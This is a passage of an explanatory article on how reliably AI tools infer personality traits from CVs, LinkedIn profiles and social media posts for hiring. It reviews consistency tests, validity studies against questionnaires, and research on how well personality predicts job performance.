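Even after averaging, scores still vary over time and between models. In the Italian data, correlations between scores two years apart ranged from 0.44 for conscientiousness to 0.60 for openness, even when Marengo and Settanni combined both models' ratings. Some people's personalities may have changed, but they had also been posting about different things. Correlations between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.58 for neuroticism (the reverse of emotional stability) to 0.83 for extraversion, so an employer that switched models would rank its applicants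 differently, especially on neuroticism.

Agreement can look much worse with résumés and smaller models. Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026), in *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)*, asked three small open models to label 72 students "high" or "low" on each of the Big Five from their résumés. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.004 on kappa, a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

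Kappa can be near zero even when raters mostly agree, if they give almost everybody the same label. One model called all 72 students highly conscientious, another 68 of them and the third 61, so any two models agreed on most students. The labels are still of little use to an employer, because they barely separate one applicant from another. The researchers chose models small enough to run on their own hardware, and larger ones might do better.

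### Identical CVs in 2026

Privacy International ran a simpler test on two recruitment products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. It examined scores for how well an applicant matches a job, not personality scores, but recruiters use both for the same purpose. Talenteria produces its match scores with OpenAI's language models. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), two staff members each wrote a short, truthful CV. One submitted it to ten identical listings for a legal officer, and the other to ten identical listings for a technologist.

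Talenteria gave identical CVs scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of ten. When Privacy International set a pass mark of 6, two of the ten identical legal officer applications fell below it. The software also applied the pass mark inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Manatal rated the same CV as both a 55% and a 78% match.

Scores from Talenteria's AI video interviews also varied. The staff members repeated scripted answers across 16 sessions, and the scores for the legal officer's script ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. Some of the variation may come from differences in the interviews rather than the scoring, because in some sessions the AI interviewer repeated a question or had to be prompted for the next one.

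Only two people took part in these tests, which is too few to calculate reliability, because reliability compares random error with real differences between people. A spread of 1.7 points would have a limited effect on rankings if applicants' typical scores ranged evenly from 0 to 10, but if most applicants score between 5 and 8, it could put them in almost any order.

Talenteria (2026) replied that AI evaluation "may involve some variability" and that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models during the tests and has since moved to the GPT-5 family. The company says its software now takes more specific criteria from each job description and that recruiters can override a score. These changes might have made the scores more consistent, but Talenteria gave no figures from repeat runs to show this. Manatal did not respond.

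The staff members also had ChatGPT write CVs using their previous jobs and the full text of the listing. These CVs scored higher than the human-written ones on both products, although ChatGPT had left blanks in them, such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" in the education section of one. The largest gap on Talenteria was 3.67 points, but this exaggerates the typical difference because it compares the best AI-written result with the worst human-written one.

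Talenteria says that it doesn't favour AI-written CVs as such, but that a CV tailored to the job description may score higher because it contains more matching terms. Privacy International suggests the same explanation, which is plausible. The human-written CVs were bare lists of jobs and education, so the experiment can't separate the effects of AI authorship and tailoring. The distinction may not matter much to an employer, because the applicants had the same work history in both versions and the one with the missing degree scored higher.

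Koizumi and colleagues tested tailoring on more people. They used a DeepSeek language model to rewrite each of the 72 résumés for a real job advertisement, then had the same three models rate both versions from 1 to 5 for fit with that job. Most ratings went up. Two of the models, which had given many of the originals a 1, 2 or 3, gave almost all the rewritten résumés a 4 or 5.

After the rewriting, each model also kept the same extraversion label for only 61% to 69% of the students. The models agreed little on job fit before the rewriting (0.112, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and even less after it (0.024). An applicant who tailors a résumé with AI can therefore expect a better rating, but which applicants rank highest depends heavily on the employer's choice of model.

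### Applicants who adapt to an AI assessor

Applicants can also change what they say about themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Most of the studies compared people who believed an AI would assess them with people who expected a human. Those who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, apparently because they thought an AI would value analytical qualities. When the researchers asked participants to consider that this belief might be wrong, the difference disappeared.

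One of the studies included a group who described themselves without any assessment. On a seven-point scale of how analytically they approach tasks, this group averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Both kinds of assessment led people to adjust their answers, but the adjustment was more than twice as large for an AI. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27% of participants would have passed only under AI assessment. That figure likely overstates the effect of the assessor, because people don't describe themselves identically twice and some would probably have passed on any second attempt.

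Most participants were paid volunteers on a research website, and several of the studies asked them to imagine an application. The effect was smaller when participants had something at stake. In one study, participants ranked eight attributes to qualify for a real research pool, and the type of assessor had an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.11. In a trial on the freelancing site Upwork, 278 applicants for an event-planning job rated how analytical they were. The average was 4.41 out of 7 if the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor and 4.02 if it mentioned a human, though the researchers could not assign applicants strictly at random. Telling people that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

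A shift like this would barely distort the ranking if everyone made it equally. But Goergen and colleagues found a weaker effect among older participants, which would put them at a disadvantage on any score that rewards analytical language. They examined many characteristics besides age, so this result could be a coincidence. None of the studies followed people into a job, so they show that applicants adapt but not how much this changes a score's correlation with performance.

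People also revise their online histories. The Next Web's *Workers are rewriting their LinkedIn histories* summarises a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that tracked 29.4 million US LinkedIn profiles. Nearly a fifth of the profiles had changes to a job that the person had already left, and AI-related additions have risen more than sixfold since ChatGPT's launch. As a result, profiles captured in 2026 overstate by about 30% how common AI skills were in 2022. These edits aren't necessarily dishonest, since someone may have used machine learning in 2022 and only later found it worth mentioning.

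### Models validated on earlier applicants

Evidence that a score predicts performance always comes from earlier applicants, because performance takes time to measure. In the earlier worked example, complete job entries had a weight of 0.10. Suppose the claims applicant now uses an AI assistant to fill in the missing dates and descriptions, and this raises the feature by one standard deviation. The predicted score rises from 3.74 to 3.84, and the percentile in the original comparison group from 72 to 84, although the applicant is no more conscientious than before. If all applicants do this, more of them clear a fixed pass mark. If only some do, they move up relative to the rest. Many applicants already use AI. Of the 72 students who gave Koizumi and colleagues their résumés, only 15 said they had never used it for a job application.

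Widespread AI writing may also make applicants look more alike. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2026), in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, warn that candidates may present themselves more uniformly even without AI writing, because they play up the same analytical strengths. When applicants' scores differ less, they become less reliable and predict less well, even if the software has not changed. For example, if real differences between applicants account for 80 units of variation in the scores and random error for 20, the reliability is 0.80. If the real differences shrink to 40 units and the error stays at 20, the reliability falls to 0.67.

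AI help could occasionally improve prediction. It might remove spelling mistakes that had lowered the scores of good applicants who write in a second language, and people who take care to tailor an application may also take care at work. An employer can't know whether such gains outweigh the losses without performance data from applicants who had these tools. Scoring the current LinkedIn profiles of people it hired in 2022 wouldn't answer the question, because some of that text was written after they applied.

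The software may change faster than the applicants do. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, and a release can include a different AI model or different scoring logic. Some of its customers can also choose which OpenAI model to use, so two employers with the same product may get scores from different models. If an employer scored applicants with such a product and measured their performance a year later, the results would apply to software about twelve releases old. Privacy International points to a more immediate fairness problem, since people who apply before an update may be competing for the same job with people who apply after it.

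Employers may not find out about an update. Rhea and colleagues noted that neither Humantic AI nor Crystal disclosed when it updated its models. But they could tell that Crystal's résumé scoring had not changed during April 2021, because the same résumés received exactly the same scores at the beginning and end of the month. An employer can run the same check by keeping a fixed set of profiles and rescoring them after each release. This detects changes in the software but not changes in how applicants write, because the profiles stay the same.

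## Whether the score measures the trait it names

Even if the claims applicant got 72 for conscientiousness from every run, document and version of the software, the number could still reflect something else, such as how fluently the applicant writes. Researchers usually check this by comparing AI scores with the same people's results on questionnaires or tests. The table gives the main results for online data.

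| Study | Material | Scoring method | Correlation with the person's own questionnaire or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts, 1,000 users | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, prompted | Big Five: 0.22 to 0.33 |
| Marengo and Settanni | Facebook posts, 1,214 users | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted and averaged | Big Five: 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Grunenberg and colleagues | CVs and short answers, 8,313 applicants | Random forest, trained | Big Five: average 0.25 |
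| Härtel and colleagues | LinkedIn profiles, 406 users | Elastic net, trained on hand-coded cues | Narcissism 0.35, intelligence 0.41 |
| Härtel | LinkedIn profiles, 406 users | Microsoft Copilot (GPT-4), prompted | Intelligence 0.24, openness 0.20, extraversion 0.20 |

These correlations are too large to be coincidence in samples of this size, so online data do contain some information about personality, but not much. If an employer picked the top half of applicants on a score that correlates 0.25 with a conscientiousness questionnaire, about 58 of every hundred picked would be above average on the questionnaire, compared with 50 if the employer picked at random.

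### Facebook posts, CVs and LinkedIn profiles

Facebook posts have given the best results for the Big Five, mostly with trained models. A meta-analysis, *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, found an average correlation of 0.34 between predictions from Facebook data and users' personality scores. Park and colleagues' model, trained on status updates, averaged 0.37. Prompted language models came close, with GPT-3.5 averaging 0.27 and GPT-4 averaging 0.31 in a study by Peters and Matz.

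Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because both models are old and the posts date from 2007 to 2012. The users were also unusually good subjects, since each had written at least 200 status updates and answered a 100-question personality test.

Marengo and Settanni used later models and later posts, from about 2016 to 2018, and found lower correlations. The correlations in their summary, 0.18 to 0.31, are corrected for random error in the questionnaire, which had only two questions per trait. For conscientiousness, the observed correlation was 0.17 and the questionnaire's reliability was 0.56, so the attenuation formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.17/√0.56, or 0.23. This is a fair estimate of agreement with an error-free questionnaire if the reliability figure is right, but reliability is hard to estimate from two questions.

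Even the uncorrected figures are close to a best case, because they average ten runs of each model over two years of posts. With only the most recent year of posts, the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for Gemini. The Italian users had posted much less, about 35 entries in that year, and the researchers adjusted for sex and age, which removes some agreement that other studies count. The results therefore don't show that newer models are worse than GPT-4 at judging personality from posts.

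CVs are closer to what an employer would score. The 8,313 Australian applicants were real job seekers, and Grunenberg and colleagues' model averaged 0.24 from their CVs alone, 0.18 from their short answers and 0.25 from both. Predictions from gender alone averaged 0.06. The researchers also compare their model with recruiters in earlier studies, who judged extraversion better than chance from CVs or LinkedIn profiles, but not the other four traits. The comparison is rough because the recruiters judged other people from other documents.

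CVs give lower correlations than Facebook posts, probably because the applicants supplied less text (about 660 words each, compared with about 4,100 from the Facebook users in the study by Park and colleagues) and knew that an employer would read it. The applicants were also high-performing students, who may have been unusually alike. If so, the correlations would be higher in a more varied group.

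For LinkedIn, the strongest published figures are for traits outside the Big Five. Härtel and colleagues' elastic net model reached 0.35 for narcissism and 0.41 for intelligence on people not used to fit it. Trained coders recorded the model's cues by hand, and a commercial product would have to extract them equally well to match these figures. Tavoosi reports that models using LinkedIn text can predict all the Big Five, but the dissertation's public abstract gives no correlations, and the university restricts the full text to campus until August 2029.

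### Copilot on LinkedIn profiles

A recruiter is more likely to paste a profile into a general AI assistant than to hire trained coders. *In the Blink of an AI* is the most direct test of how well such an assistant rates traits. Härtel asked Copilot to rate the Big Five, narcissism and intelligence from users' profiles, and compared the ratings with the users' own test scores. Agreement was better than chance for intelligence (0.24), openness (0.20) and extraversion (0.20), but not for traits that are harder to see in a profile, including conscientiousness.

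The two LinkedIn studies probably used the same 406 profiles. If so, Copilot missed information in the profiles that the trained model picked up. For intelligence, the trained model scored 0.41 and Copilot scored 0.24. For narcissism, the trained model scored 0.35, while Copilot's ratings were apparently no better than chance. Random variation between Copilot's runs explains part of the difference, and cues that Copilot consistently misread may explain the rest.

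Copilot also rated people too favourably and used only a narrow part of the scale. When most people get similar high ratings, small errors can change their ranking, which a uniform upward bias alone would not do. The bias may come partly from the LinkedIn profiles, which people write to impress employers. On Facebook, where people write to their friends, the LLMs' ratings of conscientiousness were too low.

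Härtel concludes that claims about LLMs validly inferring personality from LinkedIn are "not just overoptimistic, but potentially harmful". The data support this for Copilot with a single prompt. They are weaker evidence about a purpose-built product with better prompts or a trained model, although its vendor would still have to show that it does better.

### Why conscientiousness is hard to infer

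Conscientiousness is usually the trait employers want most, and it is often among the traits AI infers worst. In the Facebook study by Peters and Matz, it had the lowest correlation of the five traits for both models, 0.22 for GPT-3.5 and 0.26 for GPT-4, though the differences between traits were small enough to be due to chance. In the Italian data, it ranked third of five by correlation but was clearly the worst by size of error. The combined ratings differed from users' self-reports by an average of 2.01 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.05 for random guesses. Most of that error came from ratings that were too low for nearly everyone, which doesn't affect a ranking but would make any fixed pass mark meaningless.

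Marengo and Settanni connect this with a theory in personality psychology that outsiders judge a trait more accurately when it is easy to observe. Extraverted people go to parties and post about them, but a conscientious claims handler who checks the figures twice before sending a letter rarely posts about it. Longer posting histories don't seem to solve the problem. When Peters and Matz gave the models more status updates, accuracy for the other four traits kept improving, while the gains for conscientiousness levelled off earlier.

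Weak agreement between an AI score and the trait it names limits how useful the score is to an employer. In the earlier example, an AI score that correlated 0.4 with conscientiousness correlated 0.08 with performance. If its correlation with conscientiousness were 0.25, its correlation with performance would be only 0.05.

### Tests with newer models

These results may be out of date, because language models have improved a lot since GPT-4, but few tests have used newer models. Harbison and Goel tried five models on a subset of texts, the newest being a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4-mini, and all five showed similar patterns. They then used GPT-5.4-mini to label the writers of 2,468 stream-of-consciousness essays "high" or "low" on each trait. These essays, which averaged 672 words, produced the broadest evidence of personality in the study, but it was still weak. In 226 graduate students'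 introductions to their classmates, which averaged 89 words, only extraversion was detectable.

The introductions are the closest of these texts to a LinkedIn summary, because the students were presenting themselves in public and often mentioned their studies and interests. Their trait scores were uneven, so the researchers could analyse only three of the five traits.

GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, matched people's self-reported personality poorly even when it had long interview transcripts. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) gave it transcripts averaging almost 3,000 words from 518 people. The correlations between its scores and their self-reports ranged from −0.09 for extraversion to 0.16 for conscientiousness. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the transcripts and tested it on the rest,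 the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.69 in one training run and 0.72 in another.

That is far higher than anything from online data, which suggests that training on labelled cases matters more than using a newer model. But the transcripts came from five groups, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year college students, and the interviewers asked each group different questions, so a model can easily identify which group a transcript comes from. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, the model could do well just by identifying the group, which would be no use for choosing between applicants for one job. In a related test, a simpler model predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 people than on 414. That would make sense if the model only had to distinguish five groups, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that an untuned regression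 setting may be the cause.

Browsing records have produced even weaker results. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) tested several ways of having an LLM infer the Big Five from profiles of 46 web users. The average correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.10. With 46 people, a correlation of 0.10 is easily compatible with a true value of zero, although the paper treats the move from negative to positive as a real improvement.

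GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so a larger 2026 model might well do better. The LinkedIn results also suggest that improvement is possible, because the trained model found information that Copilot missed. But Peters and Matz found only a small gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Piastra and Catellani found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 when ChatGPT-4 rated written text, but the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, so recruiters can't rely on it to tell which ratings are guesses.

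### One good impression, five good scores

A score can agree with a questionnaire for the trait it names and still fail to measure that trait separately from others. The table below shows two imaginary tools that score conscientiousness and extraversion.

| Correlation between | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| AI conscientiousness and questionnaire conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AI extraversion and questionnaire extraversion | 0.30 | 0.30 |
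| AI conscientiousness and questionnaire extraversion | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| AI extraversion and questionnaire conscientiousness | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| AI conscientiousness and AI extraversion | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Questionnaire conscientiousness and questionnaire extraversion | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The first two rows show convergent validity, on which the tools are equally good. The other rows show discriminant validity. Tool A's conscientiousness score is almost uncorrelated with extraversion. Tool B's conscientiousness score correlates with the extraversion questionnaire nearly as strongly as with the conscientiousness questionnaire. Tool B's scores for the two traits correlate at 0.85, although the traits themselves correlate at only 0.15. An employer who used Tool B to find careful claims handlers and outgoing salespeople would get nearly the same ranking of candidates for both jobs.

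Psychologists have long seen this pattern in human raters and call it the halo effect. A rater who forms a favourable impression of a person, perhaps because of a confident photo or a famous employer, rates that person higher on everything else. If the same general impression accounts for 85% of the variation in each of two scores, and the remaining parts are unrelated, the scores correlate at 0.85. Adding more traits to the report adds little information, since each new score mostly reflects the same impression.

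Härtel found that Copilot's ratings of LinkedIn profiles had poor discriminant validity, meaning that scores for different traits were too closely correlated. A plausible cause is that Copilot also overgeneralized cues in these ratings, because a cue that shifts several scores makes them rise and fall together.

A milder version may appear in the Facebook data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both rated women higher than men on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. In the users' own questionnaires, women scored higher only on agreeableness and neuroticism. The models' ratings seem to lean generally in women's favor, although they may also reflect real differences in how women and men write on Facebook. Peters and Matz found that the correlations with self-reports hardly changed when they took gender into account.

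LLM ratings can distinguish between traits. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* had LLMs rate people's diaries on five areas of mental health, and each rating correlated most strongly with the self-rating for the same area. These correlations averaged 0.42 when the researchers compared people's typical levels. The diaries suited the task much better than a LinkedIn profile would, because people were writing about their own days and rating themselves over the same period. The average correlation with a questionnaire from the start of the study was lower, at 0.28.

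Another check is whether AI trait scores correlate with one another about as much as questionnaire scores do. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, using a model trained on embeddings of Reddit posts, and found a similar pattern of correlations in both sets of scores. The model also outperformed prompted GPT-4o by 45% on average. But they treated 935,102 posts from at most 1,568 people as independent samples, so the training and test sets presumably contained posts by the same authors. A model could then recognise an author's style or favourite subjects and return the scores it had learned for that author, which would reproduce the correlations between traits even if the model couldn't assess someone new.

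### Whether self-reports are the right yardstick

A defender of these tools can reasonably object that self-reports are a flawed standard. People have blind spots and flatter themselves, so a score that disagrees with a questionnaire might be more accurate. If the questionnaires were bad enough, nearly all the correlations above would mean little.

Random error in the questionnaires doesn't explain much. Correcting for it raised the Italian correlation for conscientiousness only from 0.17 to 0.23, even though that questionnaire was very short. The 100-question test in the study by Peters and Matz should be far more reliable. If its reliability for conscientiousness was about 0.90, the correction would raise GPT-4's correlation only from 0.26 to 0.27.

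Faking is a more serious problem, especially when a job is at stake. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* analyses 3,046 people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire in a high-stakes assessment. The correlations between the five traits initially ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, but fell to between −0.02 and 0.48 after the analysis accounted for faking and habits such as always choosing extreme answers. The correlation between conscientiousness and emotional stability fell from 0.60 to 0.06. Applicants who present themselves well on one trait tend to do so on the others, so the questionnaire has a halo effect too.

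This makes self-reports a weaker test of AI scores, whether the two agree or disagree. In the CV study, students who described themselves generously in the personality test may also have written more impressive CVs. A model could then reach a correlation of 0.25 partly by detecting self-promotion. Zhu and colleagues similarly describe their own results as predictions of self-reported scores, "not as direct measurements of personality itself".

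Intelligence tests can help resolve the dispute because they have right answers and don't depend on how people see themselves. If flawed self-reports were the main reason for the low correlations, AI scores should agree much better with intelligence tests than with personality questionnaires. They agree only somewhat better, with correlations of 0.24 for Copilot and 0.41 for the model trained on hand-coded cues. This isn't conclusive, because intelligence may be harder or easier to see in a profile than conscientiousness is, but it makes it unlikely that the AI scores are highly accurate and only appear weak because the questionnaires are flawed.

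The objection would be much stronger if AI scores agreed closely with ratings by people who know the person well. Peters and Matz had such ratings for 68 users, from short questionnaires completed by their Facebook friends. GPT-4's scores correlated 0.28 with the friends' ratings on average, about the same as with the users' self-reports. The friends' ratings and the self-reports also differed considerably, with a correlation of only 0.30.

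Conscientiousness was the only trait on which the models and the friends agreed with each other more than either agreed with the users. People may misjudge their own conscientiousness and outsiders may see it better, but the friends had probably read many of the same posts as the models, and both could have drawn the same wrong conclusions from them. The sample was also only 68 people, so an observed correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.48. Ratings from colleagues who had never seen the person's online profiles would be a much better test.

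AI scores can agree far more closely with strangers' impressions, but that agreement is much less relevant. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) compared ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures with the average ratings of 600 people and found correlations of 0.76 to 0.87. Most of the raters presumably knew these people only through the media, and the model had learned from a great deal of text about famous people. The study shows that ChatGPT-4 can reproduce a public reputation, but that reputation might be wrong, and a claims applicant with a short LinkedIn profile doesn't have one.

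The other kind of support would be better prediction of something outside the questionnaire, and the CV study has one such result. About 3,500 of the applicants had ticked the fields that interested them from a list of eight that included accounting, design and programming. The personality scores predicted from CVs correlated 0.14 with these interests on average, whereas the applicants' self-reported scores correlated only 0.05. Grunenberg and colleagues suggest that the predicted scores may contain less random error, or may pick up the parts of personality that matter most for work.

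The first explanation can't account for the gap. Even if half the variation in the self-reports were random error, removing it would raise their correlation with interests only from 0.05 to about 0.07. The second is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the model may base its scores partly on what students studied. Students who want to work in accounting have probably studied it and listed it on their CVs. If accounting students describe themselves as slightly more conscientious than other students, the model will learn to give higher conscientiousness scores to CVs that mention accounting. Those scores will then correlate with an interest in accounting, even if the model can't distinguish careful accounting students from careless ones.

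A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing applicants from the same field, whose CVs cover similar subjects, and checking whether the predicted scores still predict interests better than self-reports do. Employers would also need a test against an outcome other than interests. Grunenberg and colleagues propose testing both predicted and self-reported scores against job performance. If the AI score predicted performance better than the questionnaire did in the same group of people, low agreement between the two would no longer count against the score as a hiring tool.

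## How well personality itself predicts job performance

Even a perfect measure of conscientiousness would predict performance in a job such as claims handling only as well as conscientiousness itself does. Psychologists have studied the link between personality traits and job performance for decades, nearly always with questionnaires. Their results roughly indicate how well software could predict performance if it inferred the same traits accurately.

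### Current estimates

A 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, long the standard reference, gave the average correlation between each common hiring method and overall job performance. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare those correlations with mostly lower estimates from their 2022 reanalysis. The table shows some estimates from each. Results differ between workplaces, so the last column gives the range that should cover the middle 80% of results.

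| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
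| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions and the interviewers score the answers on a set scale. A work sample is a piece of the job, such as a practice claim. All these estimates correct for random error in the performance measure, so the correlations in a typical study would be somewhat smaller.

The figure for cognitive tests may still be too high. It comes from studies that are at least 50 years old, mostly of manufacturing jobs. Sackett and colleagues cite a newer analysis in which Griebe and colleagues found an average of 0.23 across 113 studies from this century. The average may be lower because jobs now involve more teamwork, which depends less on reasoning ability. If the newer figure is right, a conscientiousness questionnaire predicts performance about as well as a cognitive test.

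Of the Big Five traits, conscientiousness best predicts job performance. The other four have average correlations with performance ranging from 0.06 for openness to 0.11 for extraversion. But the correlation for conscientiousness varies from almost nothing to 0.40, so a vendor who says that research links the trait to performance is citing an average that may not hold for claims handlers.

No single estimate covers soft skills, because employers use the term for many different things. The closest entries in the reanalysis are situational judgement tests (0.26), in which applicants choose how to respond to problems at work, and ability tests of emotional intelligence (0.22).

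The conventional method most like scoring a LinkedIn profile is probably biodata, a questionnaire about a person's past, such as schooling and earlier jobs. When researchers weight the answers by how well each one predicted performance in an earlier group, the scores correlate with job performance at 0.38 on average. When they weight the answers by their own judgement of what should matter, the average is 0.22. This suggests that software trained directly on performance might do better than software trained on traits. However, the first kind of weighting needs a large sample. Psychologists also choose biodata questions to predict performance, whereas LinkedIn users decide what to mention.

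### Corrections for range restriction

Much of the drop since 1998 comes from a change in how Sackett and colleagues handle range restriction. An employer can follow only the people it hires. If it hired them for their high scores, those scores will be bunched together, and their correlation with performance will be smaller than it would have been among all applicants. Researchers can correct for this with

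corrected r = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of hires' scores. Suppose the insurer finds a correlation of 0.15 among its new claims handlers. Their conscientiousness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 15 among all applicants, so u is 1.5. The top of the fraction is 0.15 × 1.5, or 0.225, and the bottom is √(1 + 0.0225 × 1.25), or about 1.014. Dividing the two gives a corrected correlation of 0.22. If the hires' scores were as spread out as the applicants', u would be 1 and the correction would change nothing.

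The formula assumes that the insurer selected people on the score itself. If it selected them on something else that predicts performance, such as interview ratings, calculating the loss would require a fuller formula, and the loss could be larger than the one calculated from u alone.

Researchers who combine many studies rarely know u for each one, so they have usually applied the average from the few studies that report it to all the others. Sackett and colleagues argue that this makes the corrections too large. Only predictive studies can report u, because only they have applicants' scores, and restriction can be severe in those studies. But about 80% of the studies are concurrent, meaning the employees took the test after being hired by other means. For example, an employer might hire the top tenth of applicants on interview ratings that correlate 0.3 with a conscientiousness test. If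 both measures follow a bell curve, u for the test is only about 1.04, and correcting as if it were 1.5 would inflate the result.

They advise making no correction without a sound basis for estimating u. Practitioners told them that the lower figures are closer to the results in their own companies, where they had never been able to match the older estimates.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged that advice by identifying conditions in which range restriction matters in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues accept that such conditions exist but consider them rare. In their simulations, restriction had a meaningful effect when the test correlated above 0.70 with whatever the employer had used to select applicants and the employer had hired no more than 10% of them.

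Critics also point out that making no correction means assuming u is exactly 1. They cite older reviews that found similar correlations in predictive and concurrent studies, which would be surprising if restriction were much worse in the predictive ones. They prefer to estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national test norms, then reduce it somewhat because people who apply for the same job are more alike than the workforce as a whole.

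The dispute matters more for cognitive tests than for personality questionnaires. By the critics' own figures, the spread of personality scores among employees is about 90% of the spread among applicants (u of about 1.1), compared with about 70% for cognitive scores (u of about 1.4). *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection* (Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm, 2022) puts the usual corrected estimate for conscientiousness at around 0.24, close to 0.21. Either way, 0.20 is a reasonable round figure.

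### Whether such correlations justify personality tests

Psychologists have disagreed about whether a correlation of this size is large enough to justify using personality tests in hiring. *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known critique. Five of its six authors were former editors of the two journals that publish most of this research. One of them, Michael Campion, collected 12 meta-analyses of personality tests (analyses that pool the results of many studies) and found a median correlation with job proficiency of 0.10 before corrections and 0.18 after.

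Another former editor, Neal Schmitt, pointed out that the average correlation in a 1965 review was 0.09 and that the highest in an influential 1991 review, for conscientiousness, was 0.13. The 1965 reviewers had advised against using personality tests for most hiring decisions, and the 1991 review helped to revive them. Schmitt thought the main change was that researchers had started correcting the correlations, while employers still had to choose people on uncorrected scores. The former editors concluded that employers should reconsider using published self-report tests and that researchers should look for other ways to measure personality. AI scoring could be one of those ways if it predicted performance better than a questionnaire.

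Ones, Dilchert, Viswesvaran and Judge replied that traits predict more in combination than alone, and that they also predict outcomes such as leadership and career satisfaction. Tett and Christiansen replied that averages hide useful results, because a trait can help in one job and hurt in another. They thought employers should analyse the job first, then choose the relevant traits, including narrower ones than the Big Five.

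In their rejoinder, *Are We Getting Fooled Again?* (2007), Morgeson and colleagues argued against the first group using its own figures. The best combination of all five traits explained about 7% of the variation in overall performance (a correlation of about 0.26). A simple sum of the five traits had a corrected correlation of 0.23, the same as conscientiousness alone. They found the second group's proposals more promising but said there was little evidence for them yet. They also said researchers must name the relevant traits before seeing the results, because otherwise researchers who test 16 traits will nearly always find a few that seem to predict performance.

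Morgeson and colleagues were right that the correlations are low, and later research has not raised them. But the uncorrected figures slightly understate the relationship, because random error in supervisors' ratings lowers them. They also compared personality tests with cognitive tests and structured interviews, using estimates of 0.51 for each of those methods. Those estimates have since been revised to 0.31 or less for cognitive tests and 0.42 for structured interviews, so personality tests look less inferior than they did in 2007.

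Personality also predicts some outcomes better than others. In their review, *Personality and job performance*, Pletzer and Abrahams (2025) find that traits explain harmful conduct at work best, then helpful conduct towards colleagues and the organisation, and performance of core tasks least. An insurer worried about fraud by its own staff therefore has more reason to consider personality than one that wants claims processed faster.

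A questionnaire's value also depends on what the employer already uses. Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for combining six measures: a cognitive test, biodata, a structured interview, an integrity test, a situational judgement test and a conscientiousness questionnaire. With the revised estimates, the structured interview had the largest weight, 0.39, and conscientiousness had a weight of −0.04, so the questionnaire added almost nothing to the other five. An employer that uses only unstructured interviews could gain more from it. The same would apply to an AI score that accurately measured conscientiousness.

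### Faking and the shortage of applicant studies

Most of the evidence comes from people who weren't applying for a job and so had little reason to impress anyone. Watrin and colleagues pooled 102 samples, totaling 23,305 people, with both self-rated conscientiousness and supervisors' ratings of performance. The average correlation between the two was 0.17. It was 0.18 among current employees and 0.14 among applicants, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but only ten of the samples contained applicants. About 12% of the studies tested real applicants and measured their performance later, which is the situation employers face when hiring.

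People give moderately more flattering answers on personality tests when they are applying for a job than when little is at stake. Hu and Connelly (2021) found this in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, which combined 20 studies that tested the same people in both situations. In 2007, it was unclear whether such faking made the scores worse at predicting job performance. Of the 18 studies Campion found on the question, eight reported that it affected the correlation between scores and performance, and ten did not.

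Recent meta-analyses tend to suggest that personality tests predict job performance less well when the stakes are high. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) found an average correlation with performance of 0.17 in low-stakes settings and 0.13 in high-stakes ones. In matched samples the gap was much larger, at 0.27 against 0.12. The matched comparison is fairer because the groups in the other one may have taken different tests for different jobs. Range restriction may explain part of either gap, since applicants who get hired have often been through more selection.

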